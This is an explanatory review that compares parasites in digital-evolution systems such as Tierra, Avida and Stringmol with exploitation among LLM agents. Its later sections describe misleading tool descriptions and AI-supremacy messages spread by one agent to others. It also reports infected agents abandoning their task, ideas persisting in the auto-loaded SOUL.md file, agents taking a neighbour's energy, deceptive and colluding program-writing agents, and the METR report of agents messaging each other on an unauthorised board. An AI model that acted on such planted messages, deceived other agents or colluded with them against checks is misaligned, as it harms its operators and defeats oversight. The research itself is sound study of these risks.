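Their first premise is that these two parts of the genome are at least partly separate. In known replicators, the recognition signals are much shorter than genes. The second premise is that copying is never perfect, so sooner or later an error deletes part of the replicase code and leaves the recognition signal intact. The resulting genome is a parasite, because it no longer makes a working replicase but its neighbours' replicases still copy it. The third premise is that shorter genomes are copied faster and need less material, so parasites multiply at their hosts' expense.

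Tierra's first parasite lost the copying routine but kept its markers. Similarly, in test-tube experiments, Spiegelman and colleagues saw RNA molecules shrink until little more than the recognition signal remained.

The fourth premise concerns protection from parasites. A replicator would be completely safe only if its recognition signal included all of the replicase code, so that any deletion there also prevented copying. Koonin and colleagues argue that such a replicator could not last, because recognising so long a signal is a disadvantage while there are no parasites. Variants with a shorter signal take over, and parasites can exploit them. Yitzhak Pilpel, who reviewed the paper, suggested that a replicator might avoid this disadvantage and still be protected if its recognition signal were inside the replicase code. Koonin and colleagues replied that only a complete overlap gives protection.

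### When a parasite can invade

The paper puts the argument into a model of a well-mixed population, in which any replicator can meet any other. There are *R* hosts and *P* parasites. A host copies another host when the two meet, and copies a parasite when it meets one. With some of the letters changed, the equations are

d*R*/d*t* = *R*²*F*/(1 + *αe*) − *uR*

d*P*/d*t* = *qPRF*/(1 + *e*) − *vP*

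*F* = 1 − (*R* + *P*/*q*)/*K*.

*F* is the fraction of the environment's capacity, *K*, that is still free. The parasite copies *q* times as fast as the host because it is *q* times shorter. Hosts decay at rate *u* and parasites at rate *v*. *e* is the strength of the hosts' defence, and *α* sets how much that defence slows the hosts.

Suppose the hosts are alone and their number is steady. The first equation then gives *RF* = *u*(1 + *αe*). Putting this into the second shows that a few newly arrived parasites will die out only if

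(1 + *e*)/(1 + *αe*) > *qu*/*v*.

Without a defence, the left-hand side is 1, so if hosts and parasites decay at the same rate, any parasite that copies faster than its host can invade. Undefended hosts are safe only if parasites decay more than *q* times as fast as the hosts do.

A defence can exclude a parasite if *α*, which sets how much the defence slows the hosts' copying, is low enough. One example is a parasite that is half as long as its host, so that *q* is 2, and decays at the same rate. If *α* is 0.1, a defence of strength 1.25 is just enough to exclude this parasite, and it slows the hosts' copying by 11 per cent. If *α* is 0.4, the necessary defence cuts the hosts' copying rate to a third. If *α* is 0.5 or more, no defence is strong enough to exclude the parasite.

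Even the low-overhead defence is unstable. Once it has kept parasites out, a mutant host without it copies 12.5 per cent faster than its neighbours and spreads, which lets parasites back in. Koonin and colleagues see signs that defences also burden microbes, which lose defence genes significantly more often than other kinds of genes. Defences can attack the cell's own genome and block the uptake of useful genes along with harmful ones.

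The model also implies that hosts gain nothing when parasites make them scarce. Hosts and parasites both need a host to copy them, so a shortage of hosts slows both equally, and the parasites keep their advantage until the hosts die out and then the parasites do too. In Tierra, by contrast, hosts copy themselves, so a shortage of hosts slows only the parasites and the two populations can cycle.

Another reviewer, Eric van Nimwegen, accepted the general evolutionary argument but not its basis in physics. Koonin and colleagues had argued that defence has an unavoidable cost by using Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase information. Van Nimwegen objected that replicators use energy whenever they copy themselves, and that nothing suggested evolution would minimise this. He also thought the paper's language was too definitive, because a stable population might include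 some perfectly defended hosts while parasites survived on mutants whose defences had failed. Koonin and colleagues saw no evidence that this was plausible, but they changed "thermodynamic" instability to "evolutionary" instability in the title and abstract.

Van Nimwegen seems right that the argument doesn't need thermodynamics. It requires only that a defence slows down the organism carrying it and that a mutation can remove the defence.

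### The premise that Avida breaks

In basic Avida, a program's processor cannot access another program's memory. The first premise therefore fails, because a program that loses its replicase cannot be copied by another program's. Koonin and colleagues describe a replicase as a "distributable resource" that cheaters can steal, but Avida's copying code is not distributable.

The argument about the burden of protection also fails. Avida's isolation is a rule of the virtual machine and isn't encoded in any organism's genome, so no mutation can weaken it. Organisms also spend none of their own processor time on it. Enforcing such a rule may take time on the real computer, as Ray and colleagues said of Tierra's memory checks, but that slows the whole population equally and gives no mutant an advantage.

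Koonin and colleagues write that parasites "invariably appear" in computational studies of evolving replicators. Basic Avida is an exception but hardly a refutation, since they also told van Nimwegen that their model does not cover every conceivable replicator. They show that replicators cannot permanently protect themselves with defenses that burden them and that they can lose. A platform's designer can protect replicators by other means, and can also undo that protection, as researchers did in Avida by adding the inject instruction, which lets a parasite place its offspring inside a host.

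Other settings make other premises false. A researcher can switch off mutation, which no chemist can do, but evolution then largely stops. Allocating processor time in proportion to program length removes nearly all the advantage of being short, and so does giving every program the same length, as joined-tape soups do. Under either of these last two measures, parasites can still arise but are less likely to spread.

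### Strings that copy other strings

Avida's remedy cannot be used where replicators have to copy one another. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) studies such a system, called Stringmol. Its programs are strings of symbols, and two strings are more likely to bind when parts of them match well. When they bind, the code of one or both runs, and a working replicator copies its partner. Isolating the strings would exclude parasites but also end all reproduction.

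The researchers called a string a parasite on a replicator if the replicator copied it but it could not copy the replicator. They tested this by running each pair both ways round with mutation switched off. Earlier versions of Stringmol let any string meet any other, and parasites soon drove these populations to extinction, as Koonin's model would predict.

In their 2021 experiments, Hickinbotham and colleagues put the strings on a grid of 12,500 cells, where a string could bind only to its immediate neighbours. They started 20 runs, each with 100 copies of a hand-written replicator 65 symbols long. Parasites appeared almost at once. Twelve populations went extinct, and the other eight were still alive after two million time steps.

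In populations that survived the early stages, replicators spread into empty space in waves, with parasites multiplying behind them. The parasites could wipe out the replicators in one place while other replicators were spreading elsewhere. The grid did not prevent parasites from arising, and it saved fewer than half of the populations.

In one surviving run that the researchers analysed in detail, the replicators evolved to overwrite themselves with their own code before copying their partner. This adds the same delay to every copy, however short. If copying takes one step per symbol, a 20-symbol parasite copies three times as fast as a 60-symbol replicator, but only 1.5 times as fast when a 60-step delay is added to each copy.

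Later replicators in this run also tested their partners by passing control to the partner's code and copying it only if that code passed control back. Parasites soon evolved that could pass this test, because they were mutated replicators and had inherited the necessary code. The replicators evolved further checks, until only 323 of 5,671 reactions (about 6 per cent) were parasitic. With few parasites left, the replicators lost these elaborate checks, and by the end of the run parasites had returned.

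This is what Koonin and colleagues would expect of a defence that has a drawback, and this defence did have one. When Hickinbotham and colleagues took replicators from the middle of the run and grew them without mutation, the protected ones multiplied more slowly than the unprotected ones. Parasites never quite disappeared, even when the defences were strongest, so this run does not show what would happen after complete exclusion.

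Some Stringmol runs produced pairs in which each string copied the other and neither could copy itself. In Tierra, Ray had to build such partners by hand. A design that stops strings from copying one another would exclude these partnerships along with the parasites.

### RNA in droplets

RNA molecules that copy one another have the same problem. *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules* (2021) explains that most mutations would destroy a molecule's ability to copy others without stopping others from copying it. The mutated molecule can then become shorter, since it no longer needs the code for copying.

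One remedy is to divide the molecules among many small compartments for a while, then mix them and divide them again. Matsumura, Kun and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this experimentally in *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites*. The idea goes back to theoretical work on the stochastic corrector. When each compartment receives a few molecules at random, some get fewer parasites than others. If compartments with more functional molecules contribute more to the next round, this can offset the parasites' faster copying.

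Smaller compartments make it easier to exclude parasites. If droplets contain five molecules on average and a fifth of all molecules are parasites, about 37 per cent of droplets will have no parasites. With 20 molecules per droplet, the figure is only about 2 per cent. Blokhuis, Lacoste and colleagues (2018), in *Selection dynamics in transient compartmentalization*, identified compartment size and how much faster the parasites multiply as the two key parameters in their model.

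Unlike Avida's memories, a droplet can contain both a host and a parasite. Enclosing each molecule separately would not work for this kind of RNA, because a molecule needs another one to copy. Parasites can therefore arise and multiply inside a droplet, and the walls only limit how far they spread.

*Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues, 2020) describes a long-running experiment in which one lineage of parasites appeared early and persisted. Hickinbotham and colleagues point out that other, shorter-lived parasites in that experiment arose from mutated hosts, as parasites did in Stringmol.

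Compartments alone may not keep the hosts alive. According to *Sustainability of a Compartmentalized Host-Parasite Replicator System under Periodic Washout-Mixing Cycles*, they slow the parasites' takeover, but long-term survival also requires purging parasites, for example by periodically washing out some of the compartments and mixing the rest. But too much mixing seems to be harmful. In earlier experiments with RNA in droplets, replication had remained stable for more than 240 generations. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) reports that when the droplets were in a flow reactor, the RNA lost its original diversity and frequently went extinct.

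Hosts escape parasites by dispersing to droplets that contain fewer of them, which is impossible if mixing makes all the droplets alike. *Compositional memory matters for early molecular systems* (2026) presents a model that allows for partial mixing, so that differences between droplets carry over from one round to the next. It also reports measurements of how far stronger stirring evens out the droplets' contents.

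In one model, compartments do eliminate parasites. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* simulates primitive cells that need several metabolic genes to grow. The researchers turned a quarter of the gene copies into parasites that replicated 50 per cent faster than the other genes. The parasites began to decline in the second generation and had practically disappeared after about 16 generations. Parasites and useful genes did not coexist in any tested condition.

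Selection between cells can purge parasites, at least in a model. But the researchers put these parasites in at the start, and removing existing parasites is easier than preventing new ones from arising. On the evidence from Stringmol and RNA, space and compartments mainly keep hosts from going extinct, and do not prevent parasitism the way Avida's separate memories do.

### Host diversity

Excluding parasites also means losing whatever they contribute. Ray's comparison gave the first evidence of such a contribution in digital evolution. In it, 15 of 20 host size classes survived alongside a parasite, and only eight survived without one.

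Ray did only one run of each kind, so we can't tell how much of this difference was due to chance. He also counted the survivors at different times, after 30 million instructions without the parasite and 35 million with it. The extra time probably worked against his result, since it allowed more size classes to die out. He had switched mutation off, so the comparison tests only whether a parasite preserves existing diversity, not whether it creates any.

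Twenty years later, Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011), in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, tested both questions in Avida with 50 populations in each condition. Hosts had to perform at least one of nine logical functions to obtain a resource, and a parasite could infect a host only if they shared a function. Infected hosts lost 80 per cent of their processor cycles. The researchers introduced parasites early in the runs.

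They classified hosts by which of the nine functions each one performed and calculated the Shannon index, which rises with the number of types and with how evenly the population is divided among them. Parasites raised the index by 1.784 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.506 to 2.063), which is equivalent to having about six times as many equally common types.

In a second set of runs, Zaman and colleagues switched mutation off halfway through and let the populations settle. Parasites still raised the index by 1.15, equivalent to about three times as many types. This is the closest replicated counterpart to Ray's result, and the effect is in the same direction. However, Ray chose his host types, whereas the hosts in Avida had already evolved alongside parasites for 100,000 updates, the platform's unit of time.

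Two features of the Avida experiment probably make the effect look larger. The researchers excluded 18 of the 100 runs with parasites because parasites had died out in that run or its paired run. The figures therefore describe communities in which parasites persisted, and the average effect of introducing them may be smaller. The researchers also measured diversity as differences in the same functions that determined infection. The experiment's rules made a host with an unusual function safer, so some increase in this kind of diversity was to be expected. Ray's size classes had no built-in connection to parasitism.

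Parasites do not always increase diversity. *Saved by the Symbiont* (Johnson, Mendoza et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which parasites suppressed host diversity in structured populations by reducing competition between hosts.

### Complex functions

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) examines whether parasites could also make hosts more complex. Avida's language has one logical instruction, NAND, from which organisms must build the nine functions. The hardest, EQU, needs at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program for it has nearly 20 instructions that must work together. Hosts received no larger reward for harder functions.

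EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. The true rate without parasites could plausibly be as high as about 6 per cent, but that is still far below the 34 per cent observed with them. The two conditions differed only in whether parasites were present, and the result is much stronger evidence than Ray's comparison.

Rewarding intermediate steps can also produce a similar result. In an earlier Avida experiment without parasites, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers rewarded simpler functions too, with larger rewards for harder ones. A designer who excludes parasites and uses rewards instead would have to decide in advance which steps to reward.

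Having to escape from a parasite did not by itself make hosts more complex. In one variation, Zaman and colleagues repeatedly isolated a single resistant host, then a single parasite that could infect it. Hosts in these runs became no more complex than hosts that evolved without parasites. The researchers' explanation is that a diverse parasite population can still infect earlier types of host. Their parasites often performed four or five functions, whereas most hosts performed only one. A host facing such a population could not escape by returning to an old function, so it had to find a new one, which was usually harder.

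Two further treatments support this. In one, the researchers froze the mixture of parasites from halfway through the original runs. In the other, they replayed the changes in that mixture without letting the parasites respond to the new hosts. Both treatments produced more complex hosts than runs without parasites, but less complex hosts than full coevolution. The parasites' variety therefore explains part of the effect, and their continued adaptation adds to it.

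Johnson and colleagues found that parasites could also promote complex functions in Symbulation, but hosts kept switching between complex, resistant states and simpler, vulnerable ones. This may be because each organism could perform only one type of function in its lifetime. A single parasite could not accumulate functions as Avida's did, so hosts may have been able to return safely to an old function sooner.

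Greater complexity is not guaranteed either. *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (2019) describes a model in which hosts survive by predicting their surroundings and parasites by predicting their hosts. Hosts often became more complex to escape parasites, despite the penalty for complexity, but some conditions led to ecological collapse. Similarly, the elaborate replicators in Stringmol come only from the eight of twenty populations that survived.

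### Installed and evolved parasites

Avida's parasites exist only when a researcher installs them, so an experiment can compare otherwise identical populations with and without them. Stringmol has no such control. Its replicators produced parasites in every run, so it is hard to say how complex the replicators would have become without them. A researcher could approximate a control by deleting every string that met the definition of a parasite, but this would also remove mutants that might later have led to new replicators.

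However, experiments with installed parasites cannot show whether parasites would arise unaided, or whether those that did would have the same effects. The Avida researchers decided how much processor time a parasite took and which hosts it could infect. Taking much more time might have killed too many hosts, and taking much less might have put little pressure on them to change. Ray's comparison is an intermediate case, because he installed a parasite that had originally evolved in Tierra.

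Hosts sometimes got rid of installed parasites. The parasites died out in 12 of the 50 Avida runs in the 2014 study. In 11 of those runs, the hosts had first evolved EQU or XOR, the next most complex type of function. Zaman and colleagues report no parasite recoveries. In Stringmol, where any replicator might mutate into a parasite, even the best defences worked only temporarily.

Zaman and colleagues also removed the parasites halfway through some runs. The hosts in those runs ended up much less complex than hosts that kept coevolving with parasites, but more complex than hosts that had never had any.

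## Readable, callable and writable interfaces between AI agents

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a task, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result to the model and repeats. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the text it receives at each step, called its context. One agent can influence another by getting text into that context, or by changing the files, tools or budget the other agent works with. An agent may also follow instructions in text it only had permission to read, so read access can work like permission to execute.

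### Who may read, call or write

Agents that work together often share memory. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a setup in which a coordinator picks the next agent, which reads entries from a shared workspace, does its task and writes its results back. The agents never message each other directly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that control over writing to shared memory is a main concern in newer designs.

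Agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A tool is a function that runs on a server. The model chooses a tool by its name, description and schema, which lists the tool's arguments. The tool's output then enters the agent's context and affects what the agent does next (*MCPShield*, 2026). Servers also offer data, called resources. According to the software company Zuplo, the application that runs the model decides how to use them.

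Model Context Protocol (2025) also describes "sampling", an optional client feature that let a server start work on the client's language model and so use the caller's computing time. Newer documentation lists sampling as deprecated. The July 2026 revision also removed sessions, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the client a handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. An agent that found another agent's handle in a shared store could perhaps use it too, unless the server checked who was calling.

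Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for calling a whole agent. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the caller gets a card describing what the other agent can do and how to reach it, a task number, and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists as a goal that agents should cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools". The called agent does the work, so a call uses its owner's computing time.

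Registries help agents find tools. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) models a registry where developers publish entries with any description they like. Software picks the entries that best match a request, and a language model chooses among them.

The table gives the usual access rights, which a particular deployment may narrow.

| Interface | Who may read | Who may call | Who may write |
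|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | Every agent with access | Nobody; it holds only data | Often every agent with access |
| MCP tool | The caller reads its description and output | Clients that the server accepts | The server's developer |
| A2A agent | The caller reads its card, task states and results | Agents that can authenticate | Callers send messages but cannot edit its memory |
| Tool registry | Agents looking for a tool | Agents call the tools it lists | Developers publish their own entries |
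| Message board | Members, and sometimes the public | Nobody; members can only ask one another | Members post and comment |
| Common compute budget | Often nobody | Every agent draws on it by working | The operator sets the limit |

### A store that agents did not know they shared

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studied the same possibility under controlled conditions and is the clearest test of a single access right between AI agents.

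The experiment used groups of four agents, called worlds. Each agent had a short arithmetic task and a store in which it could list, read and write named entries. The instructions presented the store as part of the agent's own workspace and did not mention other agents. Two of the four tasks were halves of one problem. In one world, one agent had to find the digit sum of 861298 (34) and another the digit sum of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number.

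In that world, all four agents first looked at the store and found it empty. Each then wrote down its own result. The two partners looked again, saw an entry named after the half they lacked, read it and submitted the right answer.

Abrahamsson and colleagues then gave each agent a private store and left the interface unchanged. With a shared store, both partners answered correctly in 49 of 50 worlds in one implementation and 47 of 50 in a second, which another researcher built independently. With private stores, the figure was zero in both. This result was almost certain, because an agent could only guess without its partner's result. The more informative finding is that agents used the shared store without knowing that anyone else was there.

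Agents running GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read one another's entries in all 50 worlds when their instructions included the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting". Without that sentence, they did so in one world out of 50, in both implementations. They still looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but did not return after their partners had written in it.

Success also varied by model. In the first implementation's main experiment, both partners succeeded in 48 of 50 worlds with GPT-6 Astra, 34 of 50 with GPT-5.4 and 30 of 40 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 never succeeded in 50 worlds, and three of Google's Gemini models together succeeded once in 246. Much of the difference came from whether agents wrote anything down. Across both implementations, the store showed an agent somebody else's entry in 501 worlds, and a read followed in 493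 of them.

These rates depend on how the instructions are worded. When the second researcher wrote new instructions to the same specification, GPT-6 Astra's joint successes fell to 13 of 50, although differences in the software probably explain part of the drop. The two teams belonged to the same research group, so this is a weaker replication than one by outsiders.

No agent lost anything in these exchanges. Each partner supplied what the other lacked, as Ray's two hand-made mutualists did, so the experiment shows that agents find and use one another's work, but not that they exploit it. Rewarding agents for finishing before their partners might have given them a reason to read their partners' entries and withhold their own.

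Agents also accidentally overwrote each other's entries in the shared store. Two agents with unrelated tasks each saved an entry named "eighth_term", and the second entry replaced the first. The first agent later read back 77, recognised that this was wrong and submitted the correct answer, 52. It might not have noticed the error in a harder task. *Always-On Agents* describes a similar problem over longer periods, in which a bias in how a system evaluated its stored records passed to later agents that used the same memory.

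### Taking from a common supply

Agents can also exploit one another without reading anything. In the simulation *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents move around a grid, collect food for energy, reproduce, and leave texts that other agents can read, edit or destroy. They can also take energy from a neighbour. By the third time step of one run, an agent called being11 had announced that it was "taking another 5 energy" from being14. Being14 took energy back and warned that it would defend itself, and being11 moved away.

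The designers had put theft on the list of actions, so being11 chose it rather than discovered it. Avida's designers likewise supplied its inject instruction. Being11's choice still matters because nothing forced it to steal, but one episode does not show how often agents steal or whether stealing helps them reproduce.

A group can also ruin a common supply without anyone stealing. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), the 2024 study *GovSim* gave groups of language-model agents a renewable resource to manage, and most groups failed to preserve it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) defines a version of this problem in which even a full stock is permanently lost if every agent takes the selfish option in a single round.

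Free-riding means something slightly different here than in a public goods game. No agent contributes to the resource, and a free-rider benefits from the restraint of agents that take less.

The instructions people give agents can affect how long the resource lasts. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) tested agents set up to be altruistic or selfish. Groups of altruists lasted longer than selfish or mixed groups when conditions were harsh, but mixed groups did better when resources were plentiful. In the rich environment, groups also lasted significantly longer with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, than with the other models. Yet *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. Careful reasoning may therefore help a group in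 one game and harm it in another.

These results are hard to apply to the computing time that agents actually run on. In TerraLingua, every living agent gets one decision per time step, however little energy it has. Abrahamsson and colleagues' first implementation did have a shared compute limit, because its software allowed only eight model calls at once for 40 agents, and the rest had to wait when all eight slots were in use. Agents could not see the limit or take another agent's slot, so this was simply competition.

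### Programs that read each other's code

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the opponent's source code before choosing a move. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language-model agents write these programs. An agent could also inspect its opponent's previous program before writing its own next program. Access was read-only, so neither program could change the other.

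One of the two games was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players that cooperate get 3 points each, and two that defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The other game, the Coin Game, is played on a grid, where each player can collect its own coins for 1 point or take the opponent's, in which case the opponent loses 2 points.

The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten rounds of rewriting in each run. All the agents used the model Kimi K2.

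The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit weaknesses in an opponent's program, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents lost a moderate number of points to the other two types and mostly wrote defences. They were also the main group to copy an opponent's logic into their own programs. Such copying uses the opponent's code without taking any of its processor time.

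Programs read the opponent's code most in the first round. After that, agents relied more on what they had learned from earlier rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple programs that reciprocated cooperation and needed little code inspection.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to model a population in which types that score above average become more common. In the Coin Game, the score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on its starting mix of types. Deceptive types can therefore persist in one game and disappear in another under the same access rule. The experiments included no matching games with hidden code, so it is hard to say how much reading the code contributed to these results. People gave the deceptive agents their goal, although the agents worked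 out how to pursue it.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) varied how much programs could learn about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that was stable and the amount that selection favoured. The players are formal programs, so the results concern incentives and do not show what language models would do.

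A program called CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, shows why. Under the payoffs above, two CliqueBots get 3 points each. A player that switches to any other program makes CliqueBot defect, and so gets at most 1. Suppose instead that the programs get only partial information, which looks the same for CliqueBot as for a program that always defects. Any program that cooperates given this information will also cooperate with the defector, which will get 5. Partial access therefore supports cooperation only if it lets a program tell cooperators from defectors.

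This kind of cooperation is not always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues focus mainly on agents whose job is to check each other, where cooperating would amount to collusion. A designer might prefer to restrict what such agents can read, even though this would make them easier to exploit in an ordinary trade.

### Misleading tool descriptions

A model that chooses an MCP tool relies on text that the tool's developer wrote. Trusting that text may be reasonable if one developer builds both the agent and its tools. But MCP lets an application connect to servers from many independent developers, who may compete for calls.

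*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) tested which parts of a tool's metadata affect whether models choose it. The researchers changed one part at a time and balanced the order of the tools, because position can also affect selection. Models tended to choose a tool more often when its description explained its parameters. Tool and server names had weaker effects, which varied between models. Models also used the schema, which mainly specifies how to call a tool, to judge whether the tool suited the request.

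The same paper cites earlier experiments in which edits to a tool's description changed which tool a model preferred. A developer could therefore take calls from a better tool by editing only the description, not the code. This is deceptive competition more than parasitism, because the rival tool loses a call but the winner does not use the rival's code or computing time. The caller may lose more than the rival, because its agent spends time on an unsuitable tool and then reads the output. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* warns that a bad choice can compromise later systems as well as the immediate task.

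In these experiments, people controlled the tool descriptions. An agent with permission to publish tools might learn to do the same, particularly if it were rewarded for each call, but the experiments did not test this.

### Messages that agents pass on

The best evidence that anything spreads from agent to agent comes from messages that researchers designed to spread. Early studies used memory systems that stored incoming text word for word, so the software did the copying. According to *Always-On Agents*, Men and colleagues found in 2024 that harmful content spread more easily through shared memory than through separate memories.

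In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied messages that agents chose to adopt and pass on. They specified the ideas, from concern for whales to AI supremacy, and had a language model revise the messages over several generations, keeping those that spread best. People therefore designed these exploits, although a model wrote much of the text.

In one setting, six agents shared a programming project, and one began with instructions to spread an idea by direct message. An agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end. A message promoting AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some infected agents stopped work on the project and spent their remaining turns on the idea, somewhat as a hyper-parasite in Tierra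 uses a captured processor for its own ends.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also changed which agents could message which others. In one arrangement, the first agent could message all the others. In another, it could message only one, which could then contact the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the idea in the second arrangement. This suggests that restricting contact limits the spread of an idea, but the researchers had developed the messages in the first arrangement, so messages developed for the second might have spread the idea further.

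In the other setting, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each session, so an idea could survive only in files. One file, SOUL.md, went into the agent's instructions automatically at the start of each session, and the agent could edit it. For messages containing a request to carry out an action, the table compares infected agents that saved the message in SOUL.md with those that saved it only in other files.

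| Where the agent saved the message | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Did not pass it on effectively | Next agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the difference comes from the sender. Agents that had saved the message outside SOUL.md usually missed or ignored it when they restarted. When a message did reach the next agent, it succeeded about 71 per cent of the time if the sender had saved it in SOUL.md and 55 per cent if not.

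If each meeting infects a new agent with probability *p*, an idea tends to keep spreading when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others. That takes two meetings at 55 per cent and six at 17 per cent. An editable file that the system loads automatically could therefore determine whether an idea spreads or dies out. However, the agents chose where to save the message, and those that kept it out of SOUL.md may have been less willing to spread it anyway. A cleaner test would let only a random half of the agents edit that file.

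Agents with no task or defined role were also much more susceptible. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, and this protection held when the researchers tried to develop new messages to overcome it. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to remove the message from their files.

The messages sometimes changed in unplanned ways. After several retellings, a message promoting American dominance turned into a note about the agents' dependence on their computer infrastructure. In the examples the paper compares, infection rates did not fall as the idea faded. Agents retold the messages in terms they found more acceptable, and those versions spread well enough to persist without the researchers' original idea.

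### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, launched in late January 2026. Agents register with an API key, a code that identifies them to the site's software, and can then post, comment and vote. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), agents can link their accounts to the people who operate them but don't have to. The site cannot normally edit an agent's files or run its tools, so a post affects an agent only if the agent reads and acts on it.

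At the time of that study, the homepage listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, so nearly half of the agents must never have started a post. Attention was distributed even more unevenly. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10 per cent of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. Most posts therefore probably influence few agents, even if every agent can read them.

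*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) studied archived posts from the site that gave other agents instructions, some of them risky. Other agents responded selectively, which the study interprets as a form of social regulation. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined activity on Moltbook and found several attempts to start self-spreading ideas, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

This fits their attempt to spread messages on a local copy of the site, where the method that had worked in private conversations failed. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and reposts weakened the original message. Only a version that also relied on conventional malware spread moderately well, with Gemini 3 Flash.

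Researchers can't easily tell from Moltbook what agents do unprompted. An operator can tell an agent what to post, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the platform as having no human users in the interaction loop. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz on an exposed Moltbook database that revealed millions of API keys. Anyone with a working key could presumably have posted in an agent's name. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) questions whether the agents were interacting socially or only producing text that looked like it. A researcher would need an agent's instructions and a record of its actions, as well as its posts, to establish that it had invented an exploit there.

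## How far the comparison between digital organisms and AI agents holds

Experiments on AI agents are recent, and most of them follow a few agents through a short task. Digital evolution has a much longer record, so it is tempting to use it to predict what agents will do to one another. The prediction rests on three premises:

1. In digital evolution, exploiters arose where programs could use each other's code or resources.
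2. AI agents now have comparable access to each other.
3. AI agents vary, and people or training procedures keep some variants and discard others.

It would follow that exploiters will arise among AI agents too, unless designers restrict their access.

Part of this reasoning predates Tierra. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed markets in which programs own and trade resources. Encapsulation, a programming technique that stops one program from directly accessing another's data, would enforce ownership so strictly that programs "could no more steal than human entities can travel faster than light".

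In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that AI systems may soon evolve in the full Darwinian sense. They used Tierra's parasites to illustrate how selfish replication leads to cheating, according to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* in The Brighter Side of News. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already answered a similar argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, and the two sides have been debating since, mostly about the third premise.

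### Pairing the access rights

| Access right | In digital evolution | Among AI agents | Where the pairing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Tierra's programs can read any code in the soup | Agents read shared memory, posts and tool descriptions | Text that an agent reads can act as an instruction |
| Executing | A parasite runs a neighbour's copying routine | An agent calls a tool or another agent | A service usually runs on its owner's computer; Tierra's borrowed code ran on the caller's processor |
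| Writing | Core War's programs overwrite each other | Agents edit shared files and memories | An edit changes what the agent reads, not its underlying model |
| Control of the processor | A hyper-parasite's code keeps the caller's pointer | A message diverts an agent from its task | An agent may recognise the message and ignore it |
| Matching patterns | A jump goes to the nearest complementary pattern | A model picks a tool by its description | The model judges meaning, so wording can sway it |
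| Allotted time | Avida's parasites take their hosts' cycles | Agents draw on a common computing budget | Extra time does not turn into offspring |

The difference in execution changes who a call can harm. In Tierra, a call did no direct harm to the owner of the code but put the caller's processor at risk. A call to an agent's service uses the owner's computing time, so a caller that gives nothing in return is closer to an energy parasite than to Tierra's first parasites, which were informational. The caller is still at risk, because the answer enters its context. But the owner can charge for calls, limit them or refuse them, which Tierra's hosts could not do.

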